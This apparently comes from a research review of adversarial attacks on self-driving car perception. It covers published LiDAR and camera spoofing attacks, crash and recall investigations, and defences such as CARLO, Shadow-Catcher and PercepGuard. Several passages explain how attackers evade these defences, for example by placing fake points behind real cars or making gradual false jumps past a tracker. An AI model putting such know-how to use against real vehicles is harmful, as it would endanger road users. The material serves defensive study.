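Researchers had fooled commercial cars before. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled one car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Also in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed that small changes to the road surface could send a Tesla on Autopilot into the wrong lane, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. In tests described in EV Design & Manufacturing's *Low tech chaos*, Israeli researchers projected lane markings that made a Tesla veer into an oncoming lane in an empty car park. They also projected images of people, which made some cars brake suddenly.

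The Tesla tests are stronger evidence than the sign tests in one respect, because the car's driving changed. But Tesla has since replaced the software, so the tests are weak evidence about its current cars.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a deliberate sensor attack to make a current commercial car brake, steer or accelerate wrongly. Manufacturers may have run such tests privately. Feldman and colleagues came close with their study of flashing emergency lights, but they ran the footage from a Tesla's camera and six others through open-source detectors.

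When a driver-assistance system makes an error, the driver may correct it, and so may the separate emergency-braking function that cars often have. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) therefore includes automatic braking, collision warnings and simulated driver reactions in its tests of OpenPilot, open-source software that can steer and brake an ordinary car. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

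### Attacks in public traffic

There appears to be no published test of a sensor attack on a robotaxi in service, and no publicly confirmed malicious sensor attack on an automated vehicle in public traffic. An attack could have gone unrecognised, since a few seconds of missing LiDAR points or an unexplained stop could look like an ordinary fault.

The known interference is much cruder. In Denver, police link one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo began driverless service there in September 2026. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (2026) reports that the man blocked the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones and threw eggs at them. According to the police report cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* (2026), he placed the cones around the cars to stop them from moving. Waymo had to take the cars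 out of service for cleaning.

The cones worked because the cars recognised them and behaved cautiously. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi therefore has little reason to buy a laser. This may explain the lack of known sensor attacks better than any resistance in the sensors does.

### What outsiders cannot measure

A researcher with a production car can see what it displays and how it drives, but usually not what its software detected. Wang and colleagues could not determine why one car was more vulnerable than academic detectors, or why the attacks worked on its detection of stop signs but not speed limit signs. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the software to reduce false alarms, or that older detectors stay in cars for years, but nobody outside the company can check these explanations.

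Companies also do not have to tell researchers whether they have fixed a reported weakness. A team at the University of Florida warned some makers of thermal cameras about a weakness it had found in simulations. According to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*, the team's leader, Sara Rampazzi, did not expect to learn whether they would fix it, because such companies generally keep their algorithms secret. A software update can also remove or add a weakness without outsiders knowing.

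Outsiders can still measure how a car drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes attack-free tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ on the Mcity track. The testers set the distance and speed of each encounter and recorded how the car responded. They had only enough resources to demonstrate the method, but others could use it to compare a car's driving with and without an attack. Robotaxis are harder to test this way because the public can't buy them.

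### A demonstrated danger or a demanding experiment?

Some researchers consider the danger already proven. Homeland Security News Wire's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Vulnerable to Road Object Spoofing and Vanishing Attacks* (2024) quotes Qi Alfred Chen, a co-author of the study of nine LiDARs and of both stop-sign studies, as saying the LiDAR attacks could directly trigger emergency braking and front-end collisions. The later collision between an Autoware vehicle and a mock car supports his claim for older LiDARs and for software that depends on them, but it does not show that a current robotaxi would crash.

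Miroslav Pajic, who helped develop the frustum attack and co-wrote the survey by Zhang and colleagues, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the attack could leave a car unable to avoid a collision without aggressive manoeuvres. But he thought there was little risk of somebody setting up lasers to trick individual cars on a motorway. He saw far more risk in military settings, where a single vehicle can be a valuable target. Pajic's assessment is compatible with Chen's, which was about what an attacker can do rather than how likely an attack is.

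The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* casts doubt on the attacks on the technical grounds that a car will still detect cross traffic and brake if it misses a stop sign. This is true if the car can see the traffic in time, but a building or parked lorry at the corner may hide it. The article makes an exception for written instructions, which a vision-language model might obey despite what the car's sensors detect. The evidence for this exception comes from still images and a small robotic car.

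Predictions in this field have quickly become outdated. Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper that claimed there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples fooling object detection in automated vehicles. The following year, two teams demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. After finding zero violations in the 2023 stop-sign study, the researchers designed a better attack that did cause violations. So even if a current robotaxi resisted the published attacks, that would be weak evidence that it could resist one designed specifically for it. Outsiders have not yet been able to test even the published attacks on robotaxis.

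## What have crashes and recalls shown without any attacker?

Automated vehicles have misread other road users in several cases where nobody was trying to deceive them. These cases are documented in crash investigations, which can obtain software logs that outside researchers rarely see, and in recall reports, in which US manufacturers must describe safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update.

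### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo with cameras, radar and LiDAR, while a human operator supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

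| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
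| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Braking at 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 65 metres.

Classification errors led to prediction errors. Each time the label changed, the software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions when it predicted her path, even though they showed that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Zhang and colleagues later caused the same kind of loss of position history on purpose by relabelling a car as a motorcycle.

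The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalking. Consistently classifying her as a pedestrian might still have helped, because the software could then have used her measured speed to predict a crossing.

The planner detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

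If the software had braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, the impact speed would have fallen to roughly 17 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

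The operator looked down towards the centre console about six seconds before impact and did not look up again until one second before. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Police found that a driver could see a person in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

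Uber then changed the software so that it kept an object's movement history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the one-second delay. When Uber reran the crash in simulation, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time, though the company was testing its own software on a case it already knew about.

### San Francisco, 2023

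On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms.

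The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed its lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. Its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi then tracked her only intermittently and sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact. It had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

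Exponent concludes that this first impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It also thinks a human driver would probably have hit her. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken just over a second more.

Koopman disputes this account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that, by Exponent's own calculation, the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in its lane. That would have required an instant reaction, but the car could have started braking earlier. According to the published speeds, it was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. If it had begun braking at 3 metres per second squared one second later, it would have stopped in about 18 metres. On these figures, the first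 impact looks avoidable for a computer, though perhaps not for a typical driver, unless the redacted pages give a reason to think otherwise.

The dragging had a different cause. The software determined where something had hit the car from the object's track just before the impact. At that point, the car's own body hid all of the woman from the LiDAR except her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was set to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

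After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so unlike in Tempe, the label made no difference at this stage. The software's error was in locating her. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. The car finally stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a sign of a fault.

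Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff, who connected within five seconds, but after it had started moving. He also recommends treating both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give. There is some reason for this caution, because by the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out when it briefed state and federal safety regulators that day.

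### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The recall covered 444 vehicles.

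The stage that failed was prediction. Waymo (2024) explained that its software had wrongly forecast the pickup's movement because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo has not published the calculation, but a simple example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose a predictor assumes that a vehicle travels along its own length. If a tow truck pulls a pickup at 10 metres per second with the pickup turned 15 degrees from the direction of travel, the predictor adds a sideways speed of

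10 × sin 15° ≈ 2.6 metres per second

After two seconds the forecast puts the pickup 5.2 metres to one side, outside a normal lane, so the planner may treat the lane as free. Lou and colleagues exploited a similar sensitivity to heading by placing cardboard beside a parked car.

The second collision suggests that the error was repeatable. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so an arrangement that misleads one is likely to mislead others. Waymo began updating the fleet nine days later.

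### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release in August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. While a car was yielding to a bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

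The car had therefore detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. It then misjudged the other vehicle's intent, and the planner gave that judgement priority over the requirement to wait. The feature for clearing the way predated the update but caused this behaviour only after it, so tests of the previous version could not have revealed the error.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district said at least five of them occurred after Waymo reported a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations it was examining came after the update, according to The Straits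 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Recalls and investigations in 2026

The 2026 case most similar to the attacks on signals is a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondhand summary of Waymo's filing.

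The car had recognised the gesture correctly, but its software did not reliably keep the command in force once the officer was out of view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall. Tracking software routinely keeps a pedestrian in memory after they pass behind a lorry, and some commercial cars store a traffic sign for a minute, but this car had no reliable equivalent for an instruction. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause. It finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

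Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into closed motorway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Another 11 followed in October and November, three of them after Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November. California then barred the company's cars from motorways, and Waymo suspended motorway driving across the country. The 11 later incidents led to a second recall on 19 November, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. That recall and another on the same day each covered 4,488 vehicles.

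Some crashes under investigation involve no known misreading. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 before contact, which would have removed more than 85 per cent of its kinetic energy. The account so far is the company's own, and NHTSA and the NTSB have both opened investigations.

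These recalls all concern Waymo, but they don't show that its competitors make fewer such errors. For example, BGR mentions 58 incident reports behind an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology.

### Could somebody cause the same errors on purpose?

Many attack experiments do not establish whether a complete vehicle would correct an error in detection or prediction. The crashes show that it may not, since unstable labels and a bad forecast led to collisions on public roads involving vehicles with cameras, LiDAR and radar. The same errors might not affect braking or steering if an attacker caused them, but engineers cannot assume that a later stage would correct them.

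Three of the cases also involved a feature meant to prevent needless braking or obstruction. Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, Cruise's car pulled over to clear the traffic lane, and Waymo's cars moved to avoid blocking buses. Such features may make a vehicle harder to stop with a phantom or a deliberate obstruction. They also give a real person less protection when the vehicle has overlooked them or misjudged their position.

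The accidents are much weaker evidence that somebody could cause these errors at will. Nobody chose the labels that the car's software assigned in Tempe, and the report doesn't identify a pattern or signal that would have produced them. The Cruise crash required another driver to hit a person and throw them into the robotaxi's lane. The towed pickup comes closest to a weakness an attacker could use, because a visible arrangement of ordinary vehicles misled two cars in a row, but Waymo says it has corrected that error. The closed-lane and school-bus cases are a reason to test such corrections independently.

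### Crashes per mile

Waymo calculates that its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer causing serious injury and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. Waymo describes its baseline as statistically comparable human driving. BGR reported these figures in December 2025 without the underlying crash rates per mile.

The choice of baseline matters because human crash rates vary with the type of road, the car and the driver, and police records miss many minor crashes. If comparable human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the baseline assumes, Waymo's 80 per cent reduction would fall to 60 per cent, which is still a clear advantage provided the count of its own crashes is right.

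Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. One crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such crashes happen at random, one in 5 million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in about 200 million.

The same problem affects comparisons of deaths. Cruise says more than 40,000 people are killed on US roads each year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the human average is about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, across all types of road and vehicle. At that rate, we would expect two or three deaths in Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles, but there would still be an 8 per cent chance of none.

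Even a precise crash rate would say little about resistance to attack, because it depends on how often each situation arises in ordinary traffic:

crash rate = sum over situations of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter)

Suppose a fleet of automated cars encounters an unusual towing arrangement once in 50 million miles and hits the towed vehicle every time. This adds 0.02 crashes per million miles, which would be hard to notice in the fleet's average. An attacker who recreated the arrangement would make these encounters more frequent, so the earlier average would no longer predict the crash rate.

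## Which defences work, and which are required?

Crash rates are a poor measure of resistance to attack, so any defence has to be judged by experiments. A useful experiment measures how many attacks the defence catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes. It also includes an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get round it.

Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting act inside the LiDAR. Most other defences check the sensor data for anything that a real road user could not have produced.

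### Laser pulses cannot pass through a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, which described the black-box attack with up to 200 false points, also proposed two defences against it. One of them, CARLO, relies on the fact that a car blocks laser pulses. A spoofed car has so few points that most pulses sent in its direction travel through the space it supposedly fills and hit the road behind. CARLO calculates

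g = points behind the box ÷ all points in the cone of view that contains the box

The value of g is low for a real car and high for a spoofed one. Checking it takes about 5 milliseconds per box and settles the clear cases. For the others, CARLO divides the box into small cells and calculates what share of them the pulses passed through freely. This second test is more reliable but takes about 100 milliseconds, so CARLO uses it only when necessary. Together, the two tests take an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

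In tests on KITTI recordings with fake cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, CARLO cut the success rate of the strongest attack from more than 95 per cent to less than 9.5 per cent. The researchers also tried to beat CARLO by making the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. This attack failed, but it could only move the false points as a group, so a more flexible attack might do better.

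At least 99.5 per cent of CARLO's alarms were correct, but the test put fake cars into every scene. With one fake per scene, that rate allows for about one wrongly rejected real car every 200 scenes, or every 20 seconds for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. The wrongly rejected cars were all at least 40 metres away, which limits the danger.

The other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector instead of checking its output. A separate network processes the points from the LiDAR's own viewpoint, where the sparseness of a fake car is obvious, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives these scores along with the points. Guesmi and Shafique classify LiDAR defences by this difference, because a check like CARLO works with any detector, while SVF requires the company to retrain its own.

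CARLO is poorly suited to pedestrians and cyclists, who return few points even when they are real. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, therefore check the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. Its length is

shadow length = distance to the object's far side × object height ÷ (LiDAR height − object height)

If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road, a child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 8 metres should leave a shadow 16 metres long. Shadow-Catcher looks for points in that region and gives more weight to those near the object and the centre line, because stray reflections tend to fall near the edges. In 120 KITTI scenes, the team found a shadow behind 597 of 607 real objects.

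Shadow-Catcher detected 94 per cent of fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects. It also tries to detect attackers who add points to a real object's shadow to make the object look fake. An attacker with full knowledge of this second step needed at least 200 points to defeat it, the most that anyone had reliably injected in 2020. Sato and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into an older LiDAR. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind would work if attackers could match the LiDAR's point density.

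Shadows can also reveal real objects that an attacker has hidden. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that searches for empty regions and traces each one back to whatever caused it. The method suits objects whose shape fools the detector. It may help less when a laser floods a whole section of the scan with noise, because the noise hides the shadow too.

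### Why the frustum attack got through

The frustum attack places false points in line with a real car, so that they appear consistent with the camera image. No source code was available for the three defences, so Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack against their own versions.

| Defence | Ordinary fake objects that got through | Cost on real objects | Delay | Frustum attacks that got through |
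|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 5.5% on average | Few rejected, all beyond 40 m | 8.5 ms per vehicle | 99.8 to 100% |
| SVF | 2.3% on average | Detection accuracy 2 to 3 points lower | Part of the detector | 90.3% |
| Shadow-Catcher | 6% | 6.9% wrongly flagged | 3 to 21 ms per object | 57.8 to 90.5% |

The first three columns of figures come from the papers that proposed the defences. In the last column, the ranges cover four camera-LiDAR detectors, while the SVF figure is for one LiDAR detector.

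In these tests the fake car was 5 to 16 metres behind the real one. The real car blocks most pulses from reaching that spot, so CARLO detects few passing through the fake car. From the LiDAR's viewpoint the false points lie among those of a genuine vehicle, so they satisfy SVF. They also lie in a region that is already mostly empty, so the missing points beyond them look like a normal shadow.

The test put Shadow-Catcher at a disadvantage, because Hau and colleagues designed it for objects within about 10 metres, and a fake car at least 5 metres behind a real one is nearly always farther away. But Hallyburton and colleagues also found that Shadow-Catcher rejected 64 to 97 per cent of real objects, compared with 6.9 per cent in the original test. They attribute part of this gap to the original test's use of hand-labelled boxes, which are more exact than a detector's. A misplaced box puts the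 expected shadow in the wrong place.

The results don't cover a fake car in front of a real one, which is more likely to cause emergency braking. Apollo braked for such a fake in a separate simulation, but without any of these defences. CARLO should be more likely to detect the fake in that arrangement, because pulses that hit the real car would have to pass through the fake one first. A fake car behind a real one is still dangerous, because some detectors report only one object in that direction. If they report the fake, the real car seems farther away than it is.

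CARLO also creates a new vulnerability. An attacker can place random points behind a real car so that pulses appear to have passed through it, which makes CARLO discard the car. The attack's success rate reached more than 40 per cent at 50 metres.

Ordinary sensor fusion did well against attacks that placed false LiDAR points without regard to what the camera could see. These attacks succeeded less than about 5 per cent of the time against three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

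### Does a "pedestrian" move like one?

An attack that changes an object's label usually doesn't change its movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a system that uses this to detect misclassification. A small neural network classifies each object using only the position and size of its bounding box in successive frames, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label. PercepGuard needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second.

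On dashcam recordings, PercepGuard caught at least 99.6 per cent of attacks that got a car misclassified as a "person", when the attacker didn't know PercepGuard was in use. It also raised false alarms for 5 per cent of normal objects, so a vehicle tracking 20 normal objects would wrongly flag one of them on average.

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can design a patch that also makes the box tall and narrow, like a person's. With the largest patch, this reduced the detection rate to 85.7 per cent. The team then gave the network the automated vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. If a "person" stays at a constant distance in front of a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour, the person must be moving at that speed too. The table shows how often PercepGuard detected informed attackers who could falsify different sensors.

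| Speeds included in the check | Sensors the attacker falsifies | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| No | Camera | 85.7% |
| Yes | Camera | 99.4% |
| Yes | Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Yes | Camera and wheel-speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Yes | All three | 72.7% |

The first row comes from real recordings and the others from the CARLA simulator, so part of the improvement may be due to the difference in data. PercepGuard also detected 43 of 45 attacks in which patches were shown on a screen or projected onto a moving vehicle.

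PercepGuard did less well in later tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) compared it with the paper's own defence, which adds randomised patches to the image, on 147 attacked sequences. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781. Detecting 99 per cent of attacks with 5 per cent false alarms would give about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and unattacked sequences. The paper's defence scored 0.812 to 0.834, but its designers ran the comparison.

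PercepGuard is much weaker against attacks that falsify the box but leave the label correct. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes such an attack on camera systems that follow a chosen target. The attack makes the target appear to be at the wrong distance. PercepGuard flagged 2.8 per cent of these attacks on average, which is lower than its false-alarm rate for normal objects. The camouflage by Ju and colleagues, which makes a parked car appear to drift into the road, should also be hard for PercepGuard to detect, because the false movement is still typical of a car.

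Other defences check more than an object's bounding box. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's component parts fit its label, for example whether a supposed person has a plausible pose. Muller, Man and colleagues report that an informed attacker needs changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning about an object to detect misclassification, and stresses that defences must also be fast enough for a moving vehicle.

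### Checks across frames and between sensors

A fake object often appears suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a system that predicts from earlier scans where objects should be and compares the prediction with the detector's output. It achieved a detection success rate of 98 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent for spoofed cars, and processed 41 scans a second. Smaller objects still needed a different strategy.

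Trackers contain a simpler version of this check. In one dimension, a tracker accepts a new position if

(measured position − forecast position)² ÷ variance of the difference < 6.6

With normally distributed errors, this check accepts 99 per cent of genuine measurements. If the standard deviation is half a metre, it also accepts a false jump of up to 1.3 metres. The tracker then moves its estimate towards the false position and makes its next forecast from the new estimate, so an attacker can repeat the jump.

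Hallyburton and colleagues simulated an attack on a tracker with a 99 per cent threshold. They injected ten clusters of false points over two seconds to make a waiting car seem to accelerate towards the automated vehicle. The detector and tracker accepted eight clusters, and the resulting forecast predicted a collision in about one second. In a second case, five false clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to speed away, which could lead the automated vehicle to close the gap. A check over time limits how fast an attacker can introduce an error, but does not limit the error's eventual size.

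Camera data can reveal false movement in LiDAR data even when the movement is smooth. A defence called LIFE compares detections from both sensors and checks whether features in the camera image have matching LiDAR points. Its developers concede that it cannot detect most fakes placed behind or very near a real object, where the frustum attack puts them. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps. For vehicles that share data, *GCP* (2025) compares data between vehicles and checks it over time, because an attack confined to areas a vehicle can't see well may pass a check of a single moment.

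### Smoothing and training the predictor

If a false position reaches the predictor, the software can still reduce its effect by averaging the object's recent positions. Averaging n positions, taken Δt seconds apart, has two effects:

remaining random error = original error ÷ √n

delay = (n − 1) × Δt ÷ 2

If a vehicle measures another car's position ten times a second, averaging five measurements removes more than half of the random error but adds a delay of 0.2 seconds. A car that is really moving into the lane at 1 metre per second then appears 20 centimetres farther away than it is. Averaging eleven measurements removes 70 per cent of the error, but the same car appears half a metre too far away.

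Like Apollo's smoothing, this filter should mainly hinder sudden jumps. It would do little against AdvDO, whose paths are already physically possible for a vehicle. An attacker who knows about the filter can also search only for movements that it leaves intact.

Adversarial training changes the predictor itself. During training, the software repeatedly looks for the altered path that causes the largest error and then adjusts the predictor to reduce that error:

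choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all permitted δ]

Here θ stands for the predictor's parameters, x for the observed path, δ for the alteration, y for the true future path and L for the error. The predictor learns to rely less on tiny recent movements, but these also carry information about real lane changes, so it usually becomes less accurate in ordinary traffic. In their 2022 work on robust trajectory prediction, Cao, Xu and colleagues combined this training with other measures and reported that their predictor did 46 per cent better on attacked paths and only 3 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

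That protection covers only the alterations allowed during training. A predictor trained on cars that drift by up to a metre may not cope with a parked car whose heading suddenly appears reversed, as in the cardboard attack. Zhang and colleagues note that many such techniques offer no guarantee and that adaptive attacks remain a serious challenge for them.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have applied certification to multi-sensor fusion, although fusion alone offers no such guarantee.

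One way to obtain a guarantee is to run the model many times, each time on a small random sample of the camera and LiDAR data, and take a majority vote. An attacker can change a vote only if the sample contains altered data. Let c be the chance that a sample contains none, and p the share of votes for the winning answer before the attack. The answer cannot change as long as

p − (1 − c) > ½

Suppose each sample keeps one LiDAR point in 100 and one image block in 20. If the attacker alters 20 points and 2 blocks, the probability c that a sample contains none of them is about 0.99²⁰ × 0.95², or 0.74. The guarantee then holds if more than 76 per cent of the votes agreed before the attack.

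It disappears quickly as the attack grows. Even if the image is untouched, c falls below one half once the attacker has altered about 70 points, and then no level of agreement is enough. High-frequency removal can erase more than 5,000 points. An object designed to deceive both sensors is also hard to cover, because its shape determines every point the LiDAR records on it.

Small samples also hurt normal detection. Hau and colleagues counted an average of 42 LiDAR points on a pedestrian 25 to 30 metres away in the KITTI data. A sample of one point in 100 would usually contain none of them. Designers can keep more data in each sample, but the guarantee then covers only smaller attacks. The model also has to run many times for each scene. The proof covers only the model's output, not what the vehicle does with it.

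### What should the vehicle do about an alarm?

Deleting suspected fakes would be dangerous because attacks are so rare that most of the deleted objects would be real cars and people. If one detected object in a million were fake, then with the rates from the original Shadow-Catcher test, the check would flag about 73,000 real objects for every fake one.

Braking for everything that might be real causes a different problem. If the choice is between a full stop and no response, stopping has the lower expected cost when

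chance that the object is real > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a collision)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop once the probability of a collision reaches 0.1 per cent. An attacker can therefore stop the vehicle with an unconvincing fake, as long as the software can't rule it out.

A moderate response, such as gentle braking, can ease this dilemma when there is enough distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and detects a suspicious object 50 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at 2.25 metres per second squared if it starts at once, or at 2.65 if it waits half a second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared during that half second, it then needs to brake at only 2.29. In that time it loses 1 metre per second of speed, and a camera records about 15 more frames for checks such as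 PercepGuard. If the object were 10 metres away, there would be no time for this. An attacker who kept up the deception would also still slow the car.

Uber's test vehicle in Tempe also delayed hard braking, but the delay began only 1.2 seconds before the collision, and the vehicle did not slow down during it. Delaying braking to check is safe only if the vehicle can still stop afterwards.

Software can also monitor the planner while the vehicle drives. For example, it may reject a path that leaves too little room to stop, or bring the vehicle to a simple controlled stop if the planner fails. Zhang and colleagues consider such monitors broadly useful but most effective against large or persistent errors. A monitor needs at least some separate sensor data, because if it relies on the same misled detector as the planner, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the detector has missed.

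### UN and ISO rules

UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must have a certified process for managing cyber risks and protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false messages, false satellite signals and interference with sensors. This list clearly covers a laser aimed at a LiDAR. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a printed patch on a sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection of electrical or electronic components from cyber threats, and the patch touches no such component. The annex doesn't name patches, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an approval authority could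 ask about them. The regulation probably doesn't cover a driver who drifts within a lane to mislead a predictor.

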